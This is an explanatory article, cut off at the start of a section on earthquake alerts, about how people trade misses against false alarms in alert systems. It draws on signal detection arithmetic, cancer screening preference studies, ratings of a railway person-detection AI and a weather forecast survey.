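# Missed Detections and False Alarms: How People Weigh the Errors of Automated Alert Systems

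## Two kinds of error and what it means to weigh them

An automated alert system raises an alert when it detects signs of something harmful. Examples include smoke alarms, cancer screening tests, storm warnings, cockpit collision alerts, and software that flags faces in a crowd or essays that a machine may have written. Every such system makes two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, happens when the system raises no alert although the harm is present. A false alarm, or false positive, happens when the system raises an alert although nothing is wrong. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so they need some idea of how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

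How people weigh misses against false alarms depends on the stakes, the task and the question researchers ask. Most people who answer surveys judge a miss to be worse. Phillips, Van Bebber and colleagues (2006), in *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening*, concluded that people tend to prefer a false positive to a false negative. How much worse they consider a miss is far less settled. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, found that their typical participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more bowel cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. When researchers observe people working with an alarm rather than asking their opinion of it, false alarms often damage trust and performance more than misses do, as Müller (2025) notes in *How humans evaluate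 AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*.

### The four outcomes of an alert

The danger is either present or absent, and the system either raises an alert or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues call them hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection, terms from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. The table shows how often each outcome might occur for an invented system that checks 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

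| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 9,405 correct rejections | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from these counts. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases in which the danger is present, here 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which the system stays silent, 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 90 of 585, or about 15%. The negative predictive value is the share of cases without an alert that are harmless, 9,405 of 9,415, or 99.9%.

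Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns of the table, and an engineer can measure them by running the system on cases whose true state is known. The predictive values come from the rows and matter more to a person who has heard the alarm but does not know the true state. Botzer and colleagues show that the best response to an alert depends on the positive predictive value and on the gains and losses attached to the four outcomes. The best response to silence depends on the negative predictive value and the same gains and losses.

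### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Most alert systems measure a score, such as the density of smoke or the level of a protein in the blood, and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Dangerous cases score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap, so some harmless cases land above any useful threshold and some dangerous ones below it. A better sensor makes the scores overlap less, which can reduce both errors at once. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed detections, and lowering it does the opposite. For example, Botzer and colleagues write that a cook making a stir-fry might want a high threshold on the smoke alarm, while a quality-control team whose firm has just shipped damaged goods might want a low one on its fault detector.

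*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through a real case. Doctors can use PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate, to decide which men need a biopsy. Among 2,162 men who had all had a biopsy, 499 had clinically significant cancer. With a threshold of 0.08, the test would have missed 10 of those cancers and sent 1,400 men without such a cancer for a biopsy. Raising the threshold to 0.15 lowers sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raises specificity from 16% to 57%. That means about 130 more missed cancers and 685 fewer false alarms, or roughly five unnecessary biopsies avoided for each extra cancer missed. Lowering it from 0.08 to 0.05 raises sensitivity to 99.6% and reduces specificity to 3%. The test would then find about eight more cancers but produce more than 200 extra false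 alarms, about 27 for each extra cancer found.

As the threshold falls, each additional miss avoided brings more false alarms. A clinic whose patients would accept ten needless biopsies to find one more cancer should prefer a threshold of 0.08 to both alternatives. Ten is the exchange rate in this example: the number of extra false alarms a person accepts to avoid one miss or gain some other stated benefit, such as one life saved. Signal detection theory gives a formula for calculating the best threshold from this rate and the prevalence.

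### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

The system in the table detects 90% of dangers and stays silent on 95% of harmless cases, yet about 85% of its alerts are false. The cause is the prevalence. There are 99 harmless cases for every dangerous one, and 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one. Monaghan and colleagues give the general relation:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

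If 10% of cases were dangerous, two in three of the same system's alerts would be correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than one in fifty would be. The same is true of real tests. A coronavirus antigen test in *Disease Prevalence Matters* had a specificity of 99.1%, but only 43.7% of its positive results would be correct at a prevalence of 1%, and 7.1% at 0.1%.

Rarity also raises the negative predictive value, for the same reason. A smoke alarm that never sounded would be right in 9,900 of the 10,000 cases in the table, or 99%, so being right in 99.9% of silences is less impressive than it looks.

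Designers often deliberately accept more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that misses are worse. When hazards are rare, a low threshold further raises the share of alerts that are false, and in some air traffic control systems well over half of all conflict alerts may be false. Many alarms therefore already reflect an assumption about how the two errors compare, whether or not anyone has checked it against users' views.

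### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that misses weigh more than false alarms can be read as three different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The simplest way to weigh misses more heavily is to judge a single miss to be worse than a single false alarm. This is often a rational response to a difference in harm. Some focus-group members in *Defining the information needs of lung cancer screening participants* called false negatives a far bigger worry because further tests can clear up a false positive, while nothing can be done about a cancer that nobody has found. On a railway, a miss may kill someone, while a false alarm may only delay the train.

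A stronger claim is that people overestimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Only this would be a bias, and it is much harder to establish because it requires a measure of harm that does not come from people's opinions. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, built such a measure into a laboratory game. Participants stood to lose $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black and could pay $5 beforehand for full protection. A false alarm wasted $5, while a miss lost them $20 that $5 would have saved, a net loss of $15. A miss in this game is therefore three times as bad as a false alarm, and a participant who treated it as ten times as bad, or as equally bad, would be making a mistake.

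The game also shows how easily people can confuse comparing single errors with comparing error rates. Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10%. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a rise of ten percentage points in the false alarm rate lowers the value of the warning signal by 45 cents, while the same rise in the miss rate lowers it by 15 cents, because there are far more occasions for a false alarm. When the chance of a black ball is 50%, the figures are 25 and 75 cents. Someone choosing a warning system for a rare danger can therefore believe, without contradiction, that a single miss is worse than a single false alarm and still care more about the false alarm rate.

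Outside the laboratory, nobody has fixed values for each kind of error. Boone and colleagues told their participants that a false positive on a bowel scan leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, the 2,250 false alarms that the typical participant would accept to detect one more cancer would cause four or five perforations. Although that may look excessive, calling it biased would require an agreed way to compare a perforated bowel with a cancer found late, and with one that early treatment would not have cured.

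The remaining claim is that people trust or use a system less when it misses dangers than when it warns too often. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which means not acting or checking while it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and misses tend to reduce reliance. People may rank a miss as the worse error and still switch off an alarm that keeps waking them. Ugarov and colleagues cite the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. The rig's general safety alarm had been off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m., which may have added to the death toll.

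### Four ways to measure the weight

Ratings are the simplest method. Müller showed 33 people sequences of railway images in which red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, and asked them to grade the AI's work from 0 to 100. The highlights were actually made by hand. Faultless sequences scored 95.1 on average, sequences with a false alarm 78.8, and sequences with a miss 65.3. Such grades show which error people judge to be worse and roughly by how much. They don't show how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss, because raters give up nothing by marking an error harshly. Raters may also be grading something besides detection. Much of the gap in this experiment came from misses of people on or near the tracks, although the instructions said clearly that the AI could not assess danger.

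In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between options whose features vary, so they have to trade some features against others. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature counted in those choices. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 people in the United Kingdom nine questions each. Each question offered two screening programmes and the option of no screening, and described them by the number of cancers, deaths, overdiagnoses (cancers found that would never have caused harm), false positives and false negatives per 1,000 people. The coefficient for each feature is the amount by which one additional case changes the appeal of an option. It was −0.022 for a false negative and −0.002 for a false positive, so one miss counted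 roughly as much as ten false alarms.

Dividing one coefficient by another in this way gives the rate at which people would trade one outcome for another. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the choices of 250 women in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*. They found that the women would accept about 205 extra false positives, or 2.59 extra false negatives, to avoid one death from ovarian cancer. By that measure, one miss is equivalent to about 79 false alarms.

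Choice experiments also report relative importance, which is easy to confuse with the exchange rate. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the coefficient by the range of values shown in the survey. Participants in the study by Dennison and colleagues saw up to 50 false negatives and up to 500 false positives, and over those ranges the two errors were almost equally important, at 20% to 25% each. In the ovarian study, false positives went up to 4,000 per 10,000 women and false negatives only up to 20, and false positives had about twice the relative importance. Women cared more about false positives over those ranges, but they did not consider a single false positive worse than a single false negative.

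Boone and colleagues used a simpler version of the method. Each question compared the standard scan with one that had a sensitivity ten percentage points higher but, in most questions, a lower specificity. The researchers varied the loss of specificity between questions and used the answers to work out the largest loss each participant would accept. The typical participant accepted a loss of up to 45 points for cancer and up to 15 for polyps, a threefold difference. The rest of the gap between 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer found and six per extra polyp comes from prevalence. The researchers assumed that polyps were 125 times as common as cancers, so the same gain in sensitivity finds 125 times as many of them. The number of false alarms people accept per extra detection of one disease therefore cannot be assumed to apply to another.

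Researchers can also ask people how much they would pay for a warning. Phillips and colleagues found that this was the most common approach in early work on cancer screening, though the payments were hypothetical. Ugarov and colleagues used real money. Their 207 participants learned the chance of a black ball and the two error rates of a signal, then bid between $0 and $5 for the signal. Because the true value of each signal can be calculated, the bids can show whether people weigh an error too heavily or too lightly. Participants reacted almost equally to both error rates, whatever the chance of a black ball.

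The last method records how people behave after errors instead of asking their opinion. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots use a joystick to hold a cursor on a target while an imperfect alert on a second display warned of approaching aircraft. For one group of twelve, the alert produced as many misses as false alarms; for another twelve, it produced four false alarms for each miss. They timed how fast the pilots reacted to correct alerts, as a sign of compliance, and how long they took to notice a conflict when the alert stayed silent, as a sign of reliance. They also measured how far the cursor strayed in the meantime, a drawback of imperfect alerts that a questionnaire about the two errors would probably not reveal.

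## The view that misses count for more: trade-offs in cancer screening

Much of the evidence that people weigh misses more heavily than false alarms comes from cancer screening, where the two errors have very different consequences. After a false alarm on a mammogram, a woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and then learns that she has no cancer. If the mammogram misses a cancer, she goes home reassured, and probably nobody looks again until the next screening round or until she notices a symptom. By then treatment may be less likely to work. Hall and colleagues cite five-year survival rates of 93% for women whose ovarian cancer is found at the earliest stage and 13% for those whose cancer is found at the latest. Boone and colleagues make a similar argument about bowel cancer, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to an unnecessary colonoscopy.

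Most false alarms are also resolved without surgery. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, about 20% of European women who attend screening every two years from age 50 to 69 have at least one false alarm, but only 3% have a biopsy because of one.

Supporters of this view can accept that not every miss leads to an avoidable death. Some missed cancers are still curable when they are found later, some were already incurable, and some would never have caused harm. If one miss in ten leads to an avoidable death, a person who would accept 500 false alarms to save a life should accept 50 to avoid a miss. The number of false alarms the same person says they would accept can therefore differ greatly depending on whether researchers ask about saving lives or avoiding missed cancers.

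### A survey on mammograms

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, asked women how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved. In 1997 they mailed a questionnaire to 800 randomly selected American women, with extra women of screening age in the sample. Of the 767 eligible women, 503 replied, and the analysis covers the 479 with no history of breast cancer. About 63% of them accepted 500 or more false positives per life saved, and 37% accepted 10,000 or more.

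Mammography produces far fewer than that. The researchers assumed that 12 years of screening saves two to six lives per 1,000 women, and that 20% to 40% of women have a false positive within ten years. That is 30 to 200 false positives per life saved.

There is only weak evidence that the women answered as they did because they overestimated the benefit of screening. None of them thought that mammography eliminated the risk of dying of breast cancer, and their median guess at its sensitivity was 73%, below the 94% that the researchers took as correct. Their most common guess was that screening halves the risk of death, while the researchers put the reduction at a third, but an error of that size cannot explain answers in the thousands.

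The 76 respondents who had been through a breast biopsy that found no cancer were just as tolerant of false positives as other respondents. Of these women, 71% accepted 500 or more false positives per life saved, and 39% accepted 10,000 or more. This weakens the objection that women who have never had a false positive do not know what they are agreeing to.

The answer of 10,000 is nevertheless hard to take literally. If screening saves two lives per 1,000 women, 500 women must be screened to save one life, and 10,000 false positives would average 20 per woman. A woman who has a mammogram every year for 12 years can have at most 12. Respondents who chose this figure were probably expressing the belief that false alarms hardly matter. Other answers fit this interpretation: 62% did not want to consider false positives when deciding about screening, and 92% believed that mammography could not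 harm a woman without breast cancer.

The women did care about some harms, however. The researchers also described ductal carcinoma in situ, a breast abnormality that may never become invasive but that doctors nearly always treat. Only 6% of the women had heard of it, but after reading the description, 60% wanted to take it into account. This makes it less likely that they were dismissing every criticism of screening.

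Boone and colleagues later cited the survey as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. The survey does not support that figure, because it measured how many false positives women would accept to save a life, which is a larger benefit than finding a cancer.

### Trading specificity for sensitivity in bowel screening

Boone and colleagues' own figures, 2,250 false alarms per extra cancer and six per extra polyp, come from asking people to choose between two tests. They recruited 75 patients over 55 attending a teaching hospital for scans unrelated to cancer, and 50 professionals, including radiologists, surgeons, nurses and radiographers. Three patients could not complete the task, which left 122 participants. Interviewers first showed patients a presentation on bowel screening, while some professionals answered online.

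Each participant answered ten questions about cancer and ten about polyps. In the cancer questions, the standard scan had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while the enhanced scan had 95% sensitivity. The researchers assumed that 10 in 5,000 people have bowel cancer, so the enhanced scan would find one more of them. Its specificity fell in steps from 95% to 10%, which raised the number of extra false alarms from none to 4,250. The researchers recorded each participant's tipping point, the largest loss of specificity they would accept for the extra sensitivity.

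The exchange rate follows from the median tipping points, 45 percentage points for cancer and 15 for polyps, by a simple division:

extra false alarms per extra case found = loss of specificity ÷ (gain in sensitivity × prevalence)

For cancer, with a prevalence of 0.2%, the ratio is 0.45 ÷ (0.10 × 0.002) = 2,250. For polyps, with a prevalence of 25%, it is 0.15 ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = 6.

This formula applies the loss of specificity to everyone screened, although only people without the disease can have a false alarm. Multiplying the loss by the share of people without the disease corrects this. For cancer, that share is 99.8%, so the figure falls only slightly, to about 2,246. For polyps, it is 75%, so the figure falls from 6 to 4.5.

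The medians for patients and professionals, whom the researchers weighted equally in the overall medians, are also far apart. For cancer, the median patient accepted a loss of 85 points, or 4,250 false alarms per extra cancer found, and the median professional accepted a loss of 25 points, or 1,250 false alarms. For polyps, the median patient accepted a loss of 55 points, or 22 false alarms per extra polyp found, and the median professional accepted a loss of 15 points, or six false alarms.

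The largest loss of specificity patients could choose was 85 points, so many may have been willing to accept more. Such a test is also an odd one to want, because at 10% specificity the scan would raise a false alarm for nine in ten people without cancer. Sending all 5,000 people straight to colonoscopy would add only about 500 procedures. Some patients may have wanted something close to colonoscopy for everyone, while others may have considered only the extra cancer detected.

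The researchers tried to separate these possibilities. Whenever someone accepted the lowest specificity, the software showed them more slides about the harms of false alarms and offered the choice again. Of the 47 people who saw the slides in the cancer questions, 16 changed their minds and named a limit. Thirty participants, 27 of them patients, never named one. These non-traders were older than the rest and more likely to have no formal qualifications. Boone and colleagues kept them in the analysis, arguing that researchers should not discard strongly held beliefs.

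The case holds even without the non-traders. The 50 professionals all requested, performed or interpreted bowel scans in their work. Only three of them refused to trade, and the group would still accept a median of 1,250 false alarms to detect one more cancer. The patients said they would pay more than the professionals for better cancer detection, typically £201 to £500 compared with £101 to £200, although their household incomes were much lower.

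### Choices with several harms at once

Boone and colleagues varied only two things, to keep the task manageable. When participants also have to think about deaths, overdiagnosis or cost, they accept far fewer false alarms, though they still consider a death or a miss much worse than a false alarm.

The 250 women in Hall and colleagues' ovarian screening experiment would accept about 205 false positives per death avoided (95% confidence interval about 160 to 250). The researchers had told them that about 3% of people with a false positive would have unnecessary surgery, so 205 false positives meant about six unnecessary operations per death avoided.

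The same experiment's rate of about 79 false positives per miss avoided probably understates how much the women cared about misses. The experiment listed deaths as a separate feature of each test, so the weight on a miss covers only its other drawbacks, such as false reassurance. If one miss in ten also led to a death, the rate would rise by a tenth of the 205 false positives per death avoided, to about 100.

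The women's tolerance for false positives had limits. The researchers used their model to predict that 97% would accept a test that halved deaths from ovarian cancer and gave about 2,000 false positives per 10,000 women, while 47% would accept one that cut deaths by a tenth and gave about 3,000. The first test produces roughly 100 false positives per death avoided and the second roughly 745. These predictions fit the average limit of about 205, although the tests also differed in misses and overdiagnosis. The tests were hypothetical, since no existing method of ovarian screening has reduced deaths.

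French women were less tolerant of false positives. In *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening*, Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid (2018) asked 812 women aged 40 to 74 to choose eight times between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes differed in seven features, including deaths from breast cancer, overdiagnosis, false positives, travel time and cost. Ten more deaths lowered a programme's appeal by 1.048, and ten more false positives lowered it by 0.022. The women would therefore accept an average of 47.8 false positives to avoid one breast cancer death (95% confidence interval 24.9 to 70.8). They would accept only 14.1 overdiagnosed cancers for the same benefit, so they considered one overdiagnosis about as bad as three or four false positives. The programmes did not differ in the number of missed cancers, so the experiment measured how much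 the women valued avoiding a death but not how much they valued avoiding a miss.

The average of 47.8 is probably more than most women would accept. Sicsic and colleagues also fitted a model that let the rate differ from woman to woman. Its mean was 41.5 and its median 27.2, because a minority with very high tolerance raised the mean. They estimated that 48% of women would accept 30 false positives per death avoided and 29% would accept 50. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that American screening produced at least 30. If that ratio applied in France, about half of these women would turn the programme down. The ratio there may well be lower, since European programmes recall fewer women, but the French women's tolerance was still far below that of the Americans, 63% of whom found 500 reasonable. Women who completed the French survey were more likely than those who did not to have had a recent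 mammogram, so the researchers suspect that their estimates are too high for the population as a whole.

Differences between people are even clearer in a study of blood tests that look for many cancers at once. In *Patient Preferences for Multi-Cancer Early Detection (MCED) Screening Tests*, Gelhorn, Ross and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,700 Americans aged 50 to 80. GRAIL, which has developed such a test, funded the study and employed three of its seven authors. Participants watched a short video on false positives and false negatives, then chose eight times between two tests and no screening. Each question described the results for 10,000 people, 120 of whom had cancer.

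The researchers used a statistical model to sort participants into three groups. Members of the largest group (43%), which the researchers named "find my cancer", cared most about detecting cancers and little about false positives. The second group (41%) gave false positives more importance than any other feature. The remaining 16% were wary of screening in general and disliked both false positives and false negatives.

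Dividing the coefficient for a miss by the coefficient for a false positive gives about 74 false positives per miss avoided in the "find my cancer" group, 14 in the second group and 47 in the wary group. Participants also gave separate credit for each cancer found, so turning a miss into a detection counts twice. Including both effects raises the rates to about 131, 31 and 63. Even people who mostly preferred to avoid screening considered a miss far worse than a false alarm. Dennison and colleagues' British participants, at roughly ten false positives per miss, come closest to the second group.

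The finding that 72% of participants would choose a multi-cancer test over no screening calls for the most caution, because GRAIL funded the study and stood to gain from that result. The researchers also told participants to assume that cost and complications did not differ between the tests, which removed two possible reasons for refusing. The exchange rates are less exposed to this problem, and some of them are quite modest. In a pilot, however, participants did not respond clearly to the difference between neighbouring numbers of false positives, and the researchers dropped the level of 1,000. People may find it hard to treat 1,000 false alarms as twice as bad as 500, and exchange rates at the high end depend on their doing so.

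The table sets out the exchange rates with their units.

| Source | Benefit | False alarms accepted for it |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | One life saved by mammography | 500 or more (63% of women); 10,000 or more (37%) |
| Hall and colleagues | One ovarian cancer death avoided | 205 on average |
| Sicsic and colleagues | One breast cancer death avoided | 47.8 on average; median 27.2 in a second model |
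| Boone and colleagues | One more bowel cancer found | Median 2,250 (patients 4,250, professionals 1,250) |
| Boone and colleagues | One more polyp found | Median 6, or 4.5 if only people without polyps count |
| Hall and colleagues | One missed ovarian cancer avoided | 79 on average |
| Gelhorn and colleagues | One missed cancer of any type avoided | 74, 14 or 47, depending on the group |

Different units explain only part of the spread. The first three rows all measure the benefit as one death avoided, yet typical answers range from about 27 to more than 500 false alarms. People also don't always accept more false alarms for a larger benefit. A death avoided should be worth more than a cancer found, but Boone and colleagues' participants accepted ten times as many false alarms for a cancer found as Hall and colleagues' participants did for a death avoided. Across the studies, people judged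 that the benefit outweighs many false alarms, but how many remains very uncertain.

### What systematic reviews conclude

Reviews that pool many such studies also find that misses count for more, with similar doubts about how much more. Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, covered 22 studies with 12,174 women, 15 on screening and seven on diagnosis. They concluded that women regard false positives as an acceptable consequence of screening. In one European choice experiment they cite, more than 60% of 1,018 women would accept a 20% chance of a false positive for a 3% chance of detecting a cancer, or about seven false positives per cancer found. The reviewers rated their confidence in the conclusion as moderate, mainly because many participants had received too little information to understand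 the harms.

Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies to inform Canadian guidelines. They found that a majority of women may accept at least a few hundred false positives, including 10 to 15 that need a biopsy, to prevent one death from breast cancer. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and none of the studies looked for an upper limit. Tolerance also depended on the benefit of screening. When researchers described a fairly small net benefit, a majority of women in their forties may not have thought it worth the harms, while a large majority of those in their fifties may still have preferred screening.

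Averages can also hide people who do not trade one error against the other. Phillips and colleagues describe an Australian study of bowel screening in which 32% of participants always chose the test that saved the most lives, however many unnecessary colonoscopies it caused, while 12% always chose no screening. The first group has no exchange rate between the two errors, and the second may reject screening for reasons unrelated to either.

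Pillay and colleagues also collected quality-of-life measurements, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. A false positive lowered quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04, about the smallest change that matters to the Canadian public. A cancer that surfaced between screening rounds, as a missed cancer often does, lowered it by about 0.08, but so did a cancer found by screening and not yet treated. On this measure, a miss is only about twice as bad as a false alarm. People in the surveys gave misses far more weight than that, which must be mainly because of what may follow a late diagnosis, above all the risk of death.

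### Distress after a false alarm

The main objection from within medicine is that a false alarm causes more than a few days of anxiety, because some people wait months for a clear answer. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites data in which only 64% of women recalled after a false positive had been cleared within six months, and about 90% within a year.

Worry can also persist after further tests rule out cancer. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had had a false positive and 152 with a normal result. Eighteen months after screening, 29% of the women with a false positive reported anxiety about breast cancer, compared with 13% of those with a normal result. Seven women called the false positive the worst thing they had ever experienced. Of the 30 who had had a biopsy, eight had pain in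 the breast and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity. Yet most women with a false positive remembered it as one of many minor stresses, and 98% said they would attend screening again. The two groups reported the same quality of life.

Later studies differ on how long the distress lasts. Mathioudakis and colleagues describe two European studies that followed 671 women with false positives and 1,363 with normal results. The women with false positives were still worse off psychologically three years later. In an American study in the same review, the extra anxiety had gone within a year. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, followed 272 Danish women for three years after a false positive and found that the harm declined with time. This is consistent with the European finding, because distress can fade and still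 remain above that of women who never had a false alarm. Heleno and colleagues also found no significant difference between women cleared at the recall visit and those who waited longer.

The number of false alarms that one saved life can justify depends heavily on how long their effects last. Suppose that each false positive lowers quality of life by 0.035, the middle of Pillay and colleagues' range, and that a woman whose life is saved by screening gains 15 years in perfect health. If the loss lasts a month, about 5,100 false positives would cancel out the benefit. If it lasts a year, the number is about 430, and if it lasts three years without fading, about 140. The last case is too pessimistic, given the Danish results. But if the effects typically last a year or more, the 500 false positives that most of Schwartz and colleagues' respondents found reasonable would outweigh the benefit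 of saving one life. Most of the range that the researchers thought mammography produced, 30 to 200 false positives per life saved, would still be worth it.

False alarms may also keep some women away from later screening, even if they expect to return. In one American study in Mathioudakis and colleagues' review, 97% of women expected that a false positive would not deter them, and in another, women who had had one were more likely than others to intend to return. But *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women returned after a correct all-clear. After a false positive, 67% returned if doctors had recommended a biopsy and 61% if they had recommended an early repeat scan. After two false positives in a row, 56% returned. Other population data in the same review show a drop of only about 3%, but the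 women who stayed away had more than three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds. These comparisons do not prove that false alarms caused the lower attendance. If they did, some false alarms lead to late diagnoses, a harm that none of the choice experiments asked participants to consider.

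## How people grade misses and false alarms in transport and weather

In several studies outside medicine, people graded a system's work instead of saying how many false alarms they would accept to avoid a miss. They again graded misses more harshly than false alarms, but the difference was modest and in some situations almost disappeared.

### People near railway tracks

Müller ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants. Each participant saw 48 sequences of ten still images and graded each image, then the whole sequence. A third of the sequences contained no errors. In the first experiment, the rest contained misses of people who were either hard to see or in plain sight. In the second, false alarms replaced the obvious misses, so the AI seemed to have mistaken a safety vest, a poster or a piece of railway equipment for a person.

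In the second experiment, a miss lowered the AI's average grade by about 30 points out of 100 and a false alarm by about 16. But many of the missed people were in the train's path, while only two of the 48 sequences had an object there that the AI could falsely highlight. To make a fairer comparison, Müller looked only at errors outside the path and grouped them by distance from the train.

| Distance from the train | Miss | False alarm | Gap |
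|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 metres | 68.5 | 77.8 | 9.3 |
| 40 to 80 metres | 77.8 | 78.6 | 0.8 |
| Over 80 metres | 80.1 | 81.8 | 1.7 |

The gap averaged about 4 points across the three distances, compared with 13.5 for all errors together. Only the gap at close range was statistically significant.

Distance affects visibility as well as danger, so raters may have forgiven distant misses because the people were hard to see. Visibility did matter in the first experiment, where misses averaged 66.2 when the person was hard to see and 53.9 when the person was in plain sight. But visibility cannot easily explain why position mattered so much at the same distance in the second experiment. Missing someone more than 80 metres away was graded 80.1 if the person was beside the train's path and 56.6 if they were in it. The grade fell to 38.3 when the person was in the path and close to the train.

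Participants judged danger despite the instructions, and they mentioned position more than any other feature of the scene in their written explanations. A few marked the AI down for highlighting people who were obviously safe. Others thought it should have highlighted a pram on the tracks because a child might be inside, although this counted as a false alarm under the instructions. Some false alarms may therefore have lowered the AI's ratings only slightly, because raters did not regard them as errors.

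The number of people in the scene also affected grades, but only for misses. False alarms scored between 77 and 81 however many people were present. When the AI missed the only person present, the average grade was 50.9. With two to seven people, misses scored between 74 and 78, only about three points below false alarms. Grades for misses fell again when there were eight or more people, probably because those scenes often showed people crossing the tracks.

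Raters also judged misses more harshly when they graded a whole sequence than when they graded single images. Their grades for single images averaged 84.3 for false alarms and 76.1 for misses, a gap of about eight points, compared with 13.5 for whole sequences. A brief miss seems to have lowered their opinion of the whole sequence more than a brief false alarm did.

The third experiment put both errors in the same sequence. Faultless sequences received an average grade of 95.8, those with a miss 71.5, and those with a miss and a false alarm 65.1. Adding a false alarm to a miss therefore lowered the grade by 6.4 points, while a false alarm on its own had lowered it by 16.3 in the second experiment. (Müller's text gives the latter figure as 21.2, which does not match the averages in the paper's tables.) If the two penalties added up, sequences with both errors would have averaged about 55.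 The comparison is rough, because different people took part and the same misses scored six points higher in the third experiment than in the second. Even so, adding the penalties for single errors would probably exaggerate how badly people judge a system that makes both.

Participants did not have to act on the AI's output, and all these errors were easy to see. Müller suggests that this visibility may explain why misses were more damaging than false alarms here, although laboratory studies of people working with alarms have often found the opposite.

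### Wrong weather forecasts

A wrong weather forecast usually has milder consequences than failing to detect a person on a railway. For *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) surveyed visitors at two open days of the German weather service, where both researchers work. Posters described situations in which the visitor had planned a leisure activity, checked the forecast and then got different weather. Visitors graded each forecast by ballot on the German school scale, from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient).

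In four of the eight stories, the visitor cancelled the activity and the weather turned out better than forecast, at least at the planned time and place. These false alarms averaged 3.36. In the other four, the visitor went ahead, sometimes with adapted plans, and the weather was worse than forecast. These missed events averaged 3.85. The stories form four pairs, each sharing the same kind of forecast mistake.

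| What the forecast got wrong | False alarm | Missed event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 | 0.09 |
| Strength of a thunderstorm | 3.63 | 4.08 | 0.45 |
| Whether rain would be continuous | 3.46 | 4.35 | 0.89 |

The missed event received the worse grade in every pair, but the kind of mistake also mattered. Visitors graded a forecast that exaggerated a thunderstorm (a false alarm) more harshly than one that predicted bad weather too late (a missed event). Relative to a perfect grade of 1, a missed event worsened the grade about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. For the railway, the ratio was about 1.8, measured from the grade for faultless sequences. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and the weather survey did not include a correct forecast for visitors to grade.

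Only the location pair compares a false alarm with a miss in the strict sense, because the bad weather either stayed away or arrived without warning. In the other pairs, the bad weather came in both stories but was earlier, later, weaker or stronger than forecast. The posters did not use the terms "false alarm" or "missed event", and some visitors may not have seen the stories that way. In the story about early weather, the visitor gets back to the car on time, although heavy rain and hail start just before. Sauter and Wapler suspect that some people did not count this as a miss, which may explain why the gap for the timing pair is so small.

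The sample and the setup also limit what the grades can show. People who choose to visit a weather service are probably more interested in forecasts than most. The posters hung in a fixed order, so visitors may have compared each story with the ones before it, and the missed event about location always came first. Visitors cast 1,424 votes, 965 at the first open day and 459 at the second. (The paper also gives 615 for the second, but the votes for each story add up to 459.) Visitors could skip stories, so nobody knows how many people took part or whether the same people graded both stories in a pair.

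The results were fairly consistent, however. Four of the stories appeared at both open days, which were held nine months apart in different cities. The gap between missed event and false alarm changed by about 0.1 for location and by at most 0.04 for thunderstorm strength. Among people who visit such events, the harsher view of misses therefore does not appear to be a chance result from a single day.

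### Earthquake alerts on phones

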